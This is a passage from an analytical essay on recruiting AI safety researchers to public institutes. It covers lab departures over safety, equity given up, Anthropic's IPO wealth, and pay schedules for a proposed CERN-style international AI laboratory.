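The evidence for the other features is much weaker. AISI has more money than CAISI, fewer restrictions on whom it can hire and better links to its own government. Any of these might have attracted the senior researchers it hired, but there are too few employers to separate their effects. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their recent models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That record could attract good researchers to AISI, or it could result from AISI having already hired them.

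Fast hiring probably helps, for the reasons given earlier, but no employer has published how many candidates it lost by being slow. The effect of job security is just as uncertain, since Kelly left soon after a change of government and Christiano stayed. Higher pay at nonprofits may well draw people away from public institutes, but Irving gave family reasons for leaving AISI, and neither he nor his colleagues have said they left for the money.

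Without figures on how many job offers people turn down, the next American budget may provide the best test of what limits CAISI's hiring. NIST has asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The extra $17 million would pay for nearly 50 more technical staff at $350,000 each, under the same salary limits. If CAISI quickly fills those posts with experienced researchers, a lack of funding was probably its main obstacle. If the posts stay empty, or go mostly to people without lab offers, the more likely causes are its salaries, its citizenship rule or its politics.

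## What have people who left AI labs over safety given up, and where did they go?

Researchers who quit private labs because they think AI is dangerous may be harder to recruit to a public laboratory than one might expect. Among the best-documented cases, we know of only two people who risked or gave up equity for their principles, and both went on to write and campaign rather than work for a government. Others joined or founded another private lab, where they could expect to be well paid.

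### Who left, and why

| Left | Who | Stated reason | What they did next | Money given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–21 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others, OpenAI | Distrust of OpenAI's leaders on safety | Founded Anthropic | Not public |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Research and advocacy | Put about $2 million of equity at risk |
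| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Products had come before safety | Joined Anthropic | Not public, possibly none |
| November 2024 (announced in January 2025) | Steven Adler, OpenAI | Alarm at the pace of AI development | Co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks | Not public |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Labs are racing to build dangerous AI | Campaigning | All of his Anthropic equity |

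The reasons for leaving are sometimes more complicated than the table suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. That account comes from several former employees, some of whom also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. According to The Decoder, the group objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019.

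OpenAI had been granting equity for less than two years when Anthropic's founders left, so much of theirs had probably not vested. By Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). They couldn't have counted on that in 2021, but starting a company gave them a chance of getting rich that a public-sector salary would not have.

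### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to behave responsibly as they got closer to human-level AI.

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, saw the terms of an agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. This was unusually harsh, because employees who leave a company normally keep their vested shares.

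Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, although he didn't yet know what he would say. TIME valued the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. He found the equity hard to value, but guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, he was prepared to leave his family with about $350,000 at most. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, and he wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it.

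Piper's report came out the following month, and OpenAI then said it would not take equity from people who hadn't signed. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said the company had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. Kokotajlo therefore probably kept his shares. But he expected to lose them when he made his decision, so the decision is still good evidence of what he was willing to give up.

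He was willing to give up the $2 million to keep his right to speak, not to take a particular job. He could have signed, kept the money and quietly done safety research anywhere that would hire him. A public institute therefore can't infer from his refusal how much less than a lab it could have paid him.

He soon used that right by signing an open letter with other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked for protection for employees who warn the public about risks. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of how AI will develop.

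### Jacob Coxon's early exit

Coxon had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would have to later.

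Coxon left after four months. Anthropic's shares start to vest after six, so he got none. He hasn't said how large his grant was. Someone with the $4 million grant used as an example earlier, vesting evenly over four years, would have given up $500,000 in shares, plus two months' salary, by leaving at four months instead of six.

He still had equity in OpenAI, so he wasn't giving up everything he had earned at private labs. Axios contrasts him with other researchers who have resigned over safety, particularly from Google. They left after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

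Giving up the shares also made Coxon's later warnings more believable because, as he pointed out, he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. Kokotajlo, too, gave up equity to be free to criticise his old employer. Someone who leaves a lab to do research quietly at a public institute benefits less from giving up the same shares.

### Jan Leike's move to Anthropic

Leike co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time.

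Less than two weeks later, he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which had recently secured $4 billion from Amazon, according to Quartz. He planned to continue the same mission with a new team, working on problems such as how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check.

Leike's pay at OpenAI and Anthropic isn't public. He would have lost any unvested OpenAI equity, but Anthropic could have made up for it with a grant of its own, so he may have earned less or more at first. His resignation is strong evidence that he was unhappy with OpenAI, but almost no evidence about whether he would have worked for a public-sector salary.

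### Where people went

Leike joined an existing competitor, while Anthropic's founders started a new one. Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Leike, left OpenAI the same week and later co-founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, although he didn't publicly give safety as his reason for leaving.

Kokotajlo went into nonprofit work, as did Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI around the same time to become research director at the Institute for Law & AI. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Coxon turned to protest, and on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside the company's headquarters to more than 100 people who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement.

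None of these people went straight into government because of a dispute over safety. The closest example is Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for AISI in 2024 partly because he was uneasy about speeding up AI.

The sample is much too small to show that people who leave over safety avoid government. But someone who quits to warn the public has a good reason to avoid it, because civil servants usually can't campaign or criticise policy freely. Pay isn't the obstacle for such a person. A public laboratory would appeal more to people who left because they couldn't do good safety research, but Anthropic also wants to hire them.

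### Why public resignations are a poor guide

Most people who leave a lab don't publish a letter about it. *OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists seven safety researchers who left OpenAI within about six months in 2023 and 2024. But *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. Some of them may have taken large pay cuts and others large raises.

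Even the list of seven includes people who didn't choose to go. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, has said that OpenAI fired him.

OpenAI's exit agreement made the sample of people who speak publicly about leaving less representative. Suppose 20 people leave over safety, each with $2 million in vested equity. Nineteen sign the agreement, keep the equity and say nothing, while one is willing to lose it, refuses to sign and speaks out. The public hears only from that person and may conclude that people who care about safety don't care about money, even though 19 of the 20 chose to keep it. William Saunders, who resigned from the superalignment team in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why. We'd expect that answer from someone who had signed, though he may have had other reasons.

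Public resignations also leave out people who share the same fears but stay, such as two safety team leads at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning AI much more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees there are the most concerned.

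Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Even 26 public resignations would be only 2% of that number. Many signatories probably don't think they ought to leave, so we can't treat the other 98% as people who put money first. We also can't assume that a worried researcher is close to quitting, let alone to accepting a public-sector salary.

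### A private lab with a mission

Someone who cares about AI safety can work at Anthropic without a pay cut. In August 2026, the company offered senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, according to Fore. That is roughly 1.6 to 2 times CAISI's top advertised salary, excluding any shares.

This could hurt public employers more than an equally generous lab without a mission would, because the lab's mission raises the salary needed to hire people who would otherwise accept less to work at a public institute. The able, committed researcher from the earlier example has a £600,000 lab offer and values everything about the institute besides pay at £300,000, so the institute can hire her for £300,000. If the lab also has a mission, which she values at £150,000, the institute's advantage shrinks to £150,000 and it has to pay her £450,000. An able researcher who cares about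 neither mission is no harder to hire than before.

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reports, and many had ties to effective altruism. Fortune (2024) suggested after Leike's move that falling trust in OpenAI might be helping Anthropic recruit. Governments didn't necessarily lose these people to Anthropic, because neither AISI nor its American counterpart existed when the company was founded, and without it some of them would have stayed at OpenAI or gone to Google. The argument that Anthropic draws people away from government is stronger for those choosing today, who can pick between several public institutes and nonprofits.

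Anthropic's mission also seems to help it keep employees when richer companies try to hire them. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered a few AI researchers packages worth $100 million or more. Dario Amodei said on the *Big Technology* podcast that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that Anthropic wouldn't match such offers person by person.

As chief executive, Amodei had good reason to present his staff as loyal, and he didn't say how many had accepted. Those who refused also kept very high pay and shares that have since risen enormously in value, so some of them may have expected Anthropic to be the better investment. Turning down more money to keep a job that already pays over $1 million a year is quite different from accepting £145,000.

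Amodei worries that so much money will make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. Anthropic's interview question about its shares falling to zero is meant to help. But candidates can prepare for it, and Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. One candidate who described the interview online had admitted that he wouldn't be happy to see the stock go to zero.

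### Is safety work better done inside a lab?

Many people at Anthropic would say they have no special obligation to work at a public institute. They can study the newest models closely, with more computing power than a government is likely to give them, and the company can use what they find. Anthropic also hopes to make companies compete on safety by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the argument goes, it's better for cautious people to build it.

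Coxon rejects that reasoning because every lab can use it to justify going faster. Adler goes further, saying many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Irving came to think he had overrated research that needs deep access to a lab's models.

Much depends on the work the researcher would do. The case for joining a lab is strong for safety research that requires daily work on unreleased models. It's much weaker for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, since an employee with millions in company shares has a personal stake in the answer. One excellent researcher could also make a much bigger difference at CAISI, which is tiny next to Anthropic, provided that CAISI gets access to the models and can act on what it finds.

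I don't think either side has shown that its answer holds for most people. Choosing between them is difficult because following one pays perhaps ten times as much as following the other.

### Jay Bailey's pledge

Jay Bailey was considering a job on a private lab's safety team and worried that the money would influence him. He promised himself and several people close to him that if he took such a job, he would donate everything it paid above what a less lucrative job would.

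In the decision rule's terms, someone who makes this promise keeps only w_M in either job. If she could earn £400,000 at a lab or £120,000 at the institute, she would give away the £280,000 difference if she took the lab job (ignoring tax). She should then choose the institute whenever v is above zero, and the lab only if she prefers it for reasons other than her own pay. Someone who gets satisfaction from donating might still lean towards the lab.

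Bailey lost much of his interest in the lab job almost immediately, although he didn't have an offer yet. He lives well below his means and hadn't noticed the money affecting him before. This is one person's account of his own mind, but it's a good reason to be careful with people who say that pay played no part in their decision to join a lab, since they may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

### Does wealth make people freer to leave?

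Rich people can afford to take lower-paid jobs. Suppose a researcher sells $10 million in shares and invests the money at 4% a year. She would earn $400,000 a year before tax, about twice CAISI's top advertised salary, so she could work there without changing how she lives.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026 made many people at least that rich on paper. At the offer price of $83 a share, its employees held about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average, according to Fore. The typical employee probably has much less. If the total includes the seven founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is about $18 million. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, and excluding them too lowers the average to $11 million or less.

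It's too early to answer the question Palazzolo raised on the day of the IPO in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, because employees still can't sell most of their stock. Those other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

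They do seem eager to sell. In 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, wealth advisers describe clients who are confident in Anthropic but afraid of swings in its share price. Most ordinary employees have to arrange sales in advance and then wait 60 days, while the seven founders together sold almost $2 billion of shares at the time of the IPO.

These limits could also keep people out of government for a while. Some AI policy jobs require recruits to sell or donate their shares in AI companies to avoid a conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee who wanted such a job this winter might not be able to do either.

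But restrictions on selling give people little reason to stay at a company, since they keep their vested shares when they leave. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he found it stressful to have a huge proportion of his net worth in OpenAI shares he couldn't yet sell, but he had left anyway and had just started a company.

Unvested shares are a stronger reason to stay. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. After nine months, someone with the same $4 million grant has received $750,000 and would get the other $3.25 million at $1 million a year by staying. If their salary is $400,000, moving to CAISI for $197,200 would cut their yearly pay, including shares, by 86%.

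If the share price triples, her vested shares are worth $2.25 million, so she can better afford to leave. But the rest of her grant now pays $3 million a year, so the pay cut she would take by leaving grows to 94%.

This affects early employees less. Someone who joined in 2022 would have received all of her original grant by now, and would lose only what remains of any later ones. Early employees are also the most likely to have come from the AI safety community. If wealth frees Anthropic's staff to take low-paid work, we should see it first among them, probably from spring 2027.

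In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of nearly $11 million each. According to 虎嗅网, newly rich AI workers have mostly put their money into property and startups, and one former OpenAI employee said the luxury his old colleagues mentioned most was an espresso machine. Spending so little on luxuries should make it easier to live on a public salary. But there are no figures on how many of the sellers later took public-sector jobs, and I know of no sign that many did.

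Wealthy employees can also support safety work without leaving. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares by as much as three to one, and that about half of its staff take part. At the highest rate, a $1 million donation becomes $4 million for charity. That would pay for 11 technical employees for a year, based on the think tank IFP's estimate of what one costs CAISI. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible could reasonably decide to stay and donate, unless the field is shorter of experienced researchers than of money, as Irving's nonprofit, Resolution, believes.

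Most of these donations would go to nonprofits rather than governments, which would make it easier for nonprofits to outbid public institutes.

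## Could mission staff a large international public laboratory?

Mission alone could probably fill a few hundred posts at a large public laboratory, but not thousands while private labs are still hiring. The number of willing people falls quickly as the pay cut grows, so a bigger laboratory has to recruit people who care less about its purpose. A ban on private work on the most capable AI models would make recruitment much cheaper, but it would also give some researchers new reasons to refuse.

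### What the proposals offer recruits

Several proposals take their name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund together. The milder ones would put a "CERN for AI" alongside private labs. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose a European laboratory with 3,000 staff and a budget of €31.5 billion over three years. They budget an average of €500,000 a year per employee and expect computing power and well-known leaders to attract the rest of the team. *Building CERN for AI*, the follow-up report from the International Center for Future Generations, adds that the laboratory must be free to set its own pay.

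Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would start with a few companies and countries and gradually merge their leading projects. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he mentions prestige and resources as reasons to take part but does not set out a pay scheme.

The stricter proposals would ban other laboratories from competing. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They expect its exclusive resources, cutting-edge research, reputation and funding to attract top researchers, but they don't suggest a salary. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that the same laboratory hire from around the world, with security clearances and closed facilities.

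Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that member countries ban frontier training outside the project, and that the project contract the work out to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Researchers could keep their employer and perhaps their shares, much as engineers at NASA's contractors kept industry pay. Forethought also thinks international control would help recruit Americans who are reluctant to work for their own government, and foreigners who fear American dominance.

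### From a hundred recruits to thousands

Suppose 10,000 people are qualified to work at the laboratory, and each has an offer of £1 million a year from a private lab, close to what Anthropic spends on its average employee. The shares in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern in the surveys of PhD candidates, where a few people would give up a lot of pay and many would give up little.

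| Pay discount | Share who would accept | Recruits | Pay per person | Annual pay bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2% | 200 | £300,000 | £60 million |
| 50% | 10% | 1,000 | £500,000 | £500 million |
| 25% | 30% | 3,000 | £750,000 | £2.25 billion |

At a salary of £300,000, 200 people would be willing to come, so a laboratory that needs only 100 could turn half of them away. Its managers might reasonably conclude that mission had solved their recruitment problem. To hire 3,000, they would have to pay £750,000, and on a common pay scale the 200 who would have come for £300,000 would get the higher salary too. Compared with employing only those 200 at £300,000, staff numbers would rise 15-fold and the pay bill more than 37-fold. The last 2,000 recruits would add an average of £875,000 each to the bill, more than each would earn, because earlier recruits' pay would also rise.

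Paying each person only what they would accept would cut the bill for 3,000 staff by only 13%, to £1.96 billion. Two-thirds of them would still need £750,000 each, so the 200 who would accept the least have little effect on the total.

The €500,000 that Juijn and colleagues budget is about 55% less than Anthropic's average cost per employee. On the invented schedule, it would attract between 200 and 1,000 people. Many of the 3,000 staff would not be AI researchers, but if half were, as at AISI, the laboratory would still not attract enough researchers. It might recruit more easily among people already in Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that senior technical experts in AI companies' European offices can earn $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000. The plan's €500,000 (about $580,000) exceeds many of those salaries, but the reported figures exclude equity, which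 made up most of the pay bill at OpenAI's British subsidiary.

The schedule also assumes, optimistically, that all 10,000 people could take the job. If half of them can't move or can't pass a security check, the number of recruits at each salary halves. With 3,000 posts and an average stay of three years, the laboratory would also need 1,000 new people a year. But filling the posts initially takes everyone who would work for £750,000, so the laboratory couldn't replace anyone who left unless it raised pay again or new people entered the field.

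People may become more willing to join as the laboratory grows. A researcher who wouldn't join a team of 20 might join 1,000 excellent colleagues, and Juijn and colleagues credit Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano with drawing technical staff to the British and American institutes. But someone who joins a staff of 2,000 usually can't shape the laboratory's direction as the tenth recruit can, which may make joining less appealing. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

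Governments could also rely less on mission by paying more. Raising average pay in Juijn and colleagues' budget to €1.1 million, roughly Anthropic's level, would cost another €5.4 billion over three years. This would increase the total budget by only 17%, because most of the money goes on chips and buildings. Governments that can afford the computers could probably afford the higher pay too, but it would be harder to persuade voters that thousands of public employees should earn over €1 million a year.

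### What a ban on private frontier work would change

A ban on training more capable models would lower what researchers could earn elsewhere. Private labs pay £1 million because they expect to profit from those models. Under a ban, a researcher's best alternative might be £400,000 at a trading firm, so the laboratory's £300,000 salary would be a 25% pay cut instead of a 70% one.

If the shares in the table applied to these new offers, the laboratory could hire 3,000 people for £900 million a year instead of £2.25 billion. It would do even better if each person's v, the value they put on everything besides pay, stayed the same in pounds, because at least 3,000 people had a v of £250,000 or more and the gap to cover is now only £100,000.

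How far outside offers fall depends on how much computation governments let companies use to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10²⁴ operations (the basic calculations a computer performs) and would exempt narrow systems such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. Forethought's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Companies could still train quite large models under that limit, so they might keep paying many researchers nearly as much as they do now. Under either limit, companies could keep selling their existing models and would need engineers to build products with them.

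Countries outside the agreement could also compete for staff. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Such a company might pay a displaced American researcher very well. Scher and colleagues therefore want a coalition led by the United States and China, with sanctions and visa bans for countries that refuse to cooperate.

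Some researchers would refuse to work for the laboratory at any realistic salary. Those who think the ban is wrong may not want to work for the body that replaced their employer. They may also have lost much of their wealth if the ban made their shares fall, which would make a public salary harder to live on. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until people know how to do so safely, possibly for decades. Researchers who agree with them might also refuse to join a laboratory that planned to build it sooner. If a fifth of the 10,000 refused on principle and the rest accepted at the same rate as before, a 25% discount would attract 2,400 people instead of 3,000.

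The working conditions could put off more candidates. Staff at the laboratory Hausenloy and colleagues propose would work in separate groups under lifestyle monitoring, and could go to prison for revealing classified information. They would also have to agree not to work on similar AI projects after leaving. These rules would remove most of the freedom to publish and much of the later career value that attract people to AISI. But the laboratory could offer the only legal way to work on the most advanced models, which might matter more to someone with a strong taste for science.

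A ban would also leave thousands of people who know how to build advanced AI but don't work at the laboratory. *Article IX* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty cites a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which funded civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reports that the director of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute named the center as one of several outside sources of money. An AI laboratory might employ more people than it needed, to keep them from working for countries outside the agreement. That would cost more per person than the center's programme did, because AI researchers would still have good offers from finance.

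### How CERN pays its staff

Like many international organisations, CERN follows the principle that professional pay should attract people from every member country, including those with the highest salaries. It compares its pay with other employers' every five years. Evrard's talk *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?* (2025), given for CERN's Staff Association, reports that Swiss high-tech industry paid 41% more than CERN in 2010, 31% more in 2015 and 9% more in 2021. CERN's pay was therefore 29%, 24% and 8% lower than the industry's. The association represents employees, so it had a reason to stress these gaps, but even the largest is far below 70%.

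The same principle, applied strictly, would require an AI laboratory with American members to pay enough to recruit in San Francisco. CERN's members haven't applied it that strictly. They made no general pay increase to close the gap in 2015 or 2021, and the rules let them take the budget into account.

CERN also offers family allowances, help with school fees and moving costs, a pension and health insurance. Like many international organisations, it applies its own internal tax, and its host countries don't charge income tax on staff salaries. A similar exemption could make an AI researcher's pay cut much smaller. If she would pay 40% tax on a £1 million offer, she would keep £600,000. Taking an untaxed £300,000 instead would cut her take-home pay by 50%, although the salary is 70% lower before tax. On the invented schedule, the exemption could therefore raise the number of recruits from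 200 to 1,000 without raising salaries. Americans might gain less, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

CERN is weaker on job security. In a staff survey that Evrard summarises, people asked CERN to award permanent contracts sooner, and some questioned whether anyone over 35 should still apply for a temporary post. Others complained of bureaucracy, or said their jobs were so specialised that they would struggle to find work in industry.

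National politics complicates hiring too. Germany pays about 20% of CERN's budget but supplies 6% of its staff, and Britain pays 15% and supplies 7%. Several underrepresented countries have said that their support for future projects might depend on CERN hiring more of their people. An AI laboratory would probably have the same problem with the United States, which would be a large contributor and whose researchers have the best outside offers.

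CERN can recruit physicists because no company runs a rival to its Large Hadron Collider. A physicist can earn more at a bank or a software company, but she has to give up particle physics. An AI researcher who turns down a public laboratory can do similar work at a private lab, for more money and possibly with better equipment. Banning private frontier work would put AI researchers in a position closer to the physicist's.

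CERN also doesn't employ many of the scientists who use it. *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures* (2025) explains that visiting researchers come for limited periods and also work on their projects at their home institutes. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, their return home is one of the main ways CERN benefits its member countries. An AI laboratory could borrow university researchers in the same way, but most of the people it would want work for its competitors.

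### Star salaries or strong institutions?

In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (*Nature*, 2026), Sanders and Schneier argue that public institutions shouldn't try to match private pay. They think teams produce the most important science, and cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger groups had more impact. They also argue that a good institution outlasts any individual. They want universities and mission-driven laboratories to raise pay for students and junior researchers, limit it for stars, and compete by offering a public purpose and intellectual freedom.

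They are probably right about the largest packages. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, which would pay for almost 50 people at Anthropic's average cost per person. High pay also doesn't guarantee loyalty. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* describes elite researchers moving from lab to lab even though each lab has offered them almost everything money can buy.

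In a direct reply, Pacheco-Torgal (2026), in *Harvard Is Wrong*, contends that underpaying talented people harms science more than high salaries do. This argument is stronger for a large laboratory than for a single star. If good research depends on teams, the laboratory needs hundreds of able people at once, and it has to pay enough to attract the last of them, even if it pays everyone equally.

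Sanders and Schneier's own examples suggest the same. They praise Google DeepMind as an institution, but it pays private-lab salaries. They also praise Apertus, an open language model built by Swiss public institutions, but say its makers never meant it to compete with frontier labs. Apertus is good evidence that researchers on public salaries can build useful AI, but not that they could staff a frontier laboratory. Intellectual freedom alone wouldn't close the pay gap either, since Sanders and Schneier say researchers accept roughly 20% less pay for jobs that let them publish, which is close to Stern's estimate.

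### Comparing the remedies

A public laboratory has several ways to recruit besides appealing to its mission. Most of them work much better under one type of proposal than the other.

| Remedy | Laboratory alongside private labs | Only legal laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special pay scale | Essential for hiring thousands | Still useful, but at much lower salaries |
| Secondments | Useful if private labs agree | Limited to universities and permitted businesses |
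| Fixed terms | Limit what each recruit gives up | Less useful if leavers can't continue similar work |
| Computing resources | Private labs can spend more | Very attractive, with no legal rival |
| Freedom to publish | Attractive for work that isn't sensitive | Mostly lost to secrecy |

A laboratory can offer special pay only if its legal form allows it and its managers are willing to use that freedom. The International Center for Future Generations recommends a Joint Undertaking, an independent EU body that can set its own employment terms. It likewise argues that RAISE, an EU initiative on AI in science, needs independence from the Commission to offer competitive wages. But EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's supercomputers, chose restrictive hiring conditions. It missed its recruitment target and had only 36 staff by the end of 2023. It blamed a shortage of administrators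 as well as the difficulty of finding specialists.

Secondments could bring in experienced people without requiring them to give up their jobs. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which studies how the American government could find experts in a crisis, notes that most people with the relevant skills work outside government. A private lab might lend some of them for a few months during an emergency. It has less reason to lend its best researchers for years to a rival laboratory, where they would work beside its competitors' staff. Brundage suggests dividing technical secrets among teams to limit leaks, though he worries about the effect on the laboratory's culture.

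Fixed terms limit the total pay a recruit gives up, but two years may be too short for the work. The International Center for Future Generations wants research programmes to last five to seven years, so a laboratory that hired on two-year terms would have to replace most of a team at least twice during a programme. A researcher who turned down £1 million a year to work for £300,000 a year would give up £3.5 million to £4.9 million by staying for a whole programme.

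Computing resources can attract people whom a modest salary wouldn't. UK AISI advertises its computing resources to applicants, and Juijn and colleagues believe many academics joined companies mainly to test their ideas at a larger scale. But a public laboratory would struggle to match private spending. Sanders and Schneier report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, about ten times the proposed European laboratory's three-year budget. The laboratory might still give each researcher plenty of computing power, since it would have few customers to serve.

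Letting researchers publish freely costs a laboratory little, but it conflicts with security. Juijn and colleagues would keep most research open and protect only the sensitive part. That would be a better fit for someone studying how models work than for someone building the most capable ones.

A public laboratory could also offer equity. Forethought's project would sell shares to countries, companies and individuals, and a commenter on *A Narrow Path*, another plan for an international laboratory, suggests selling stock and subscriptions. Giving staff some of the shares would raise their total pay without increasing the salary budget. But the shares would also give staff a financial stake in releasing models, the conflict of interest that OpenAI tried to limit when it introduced equity in 2019.
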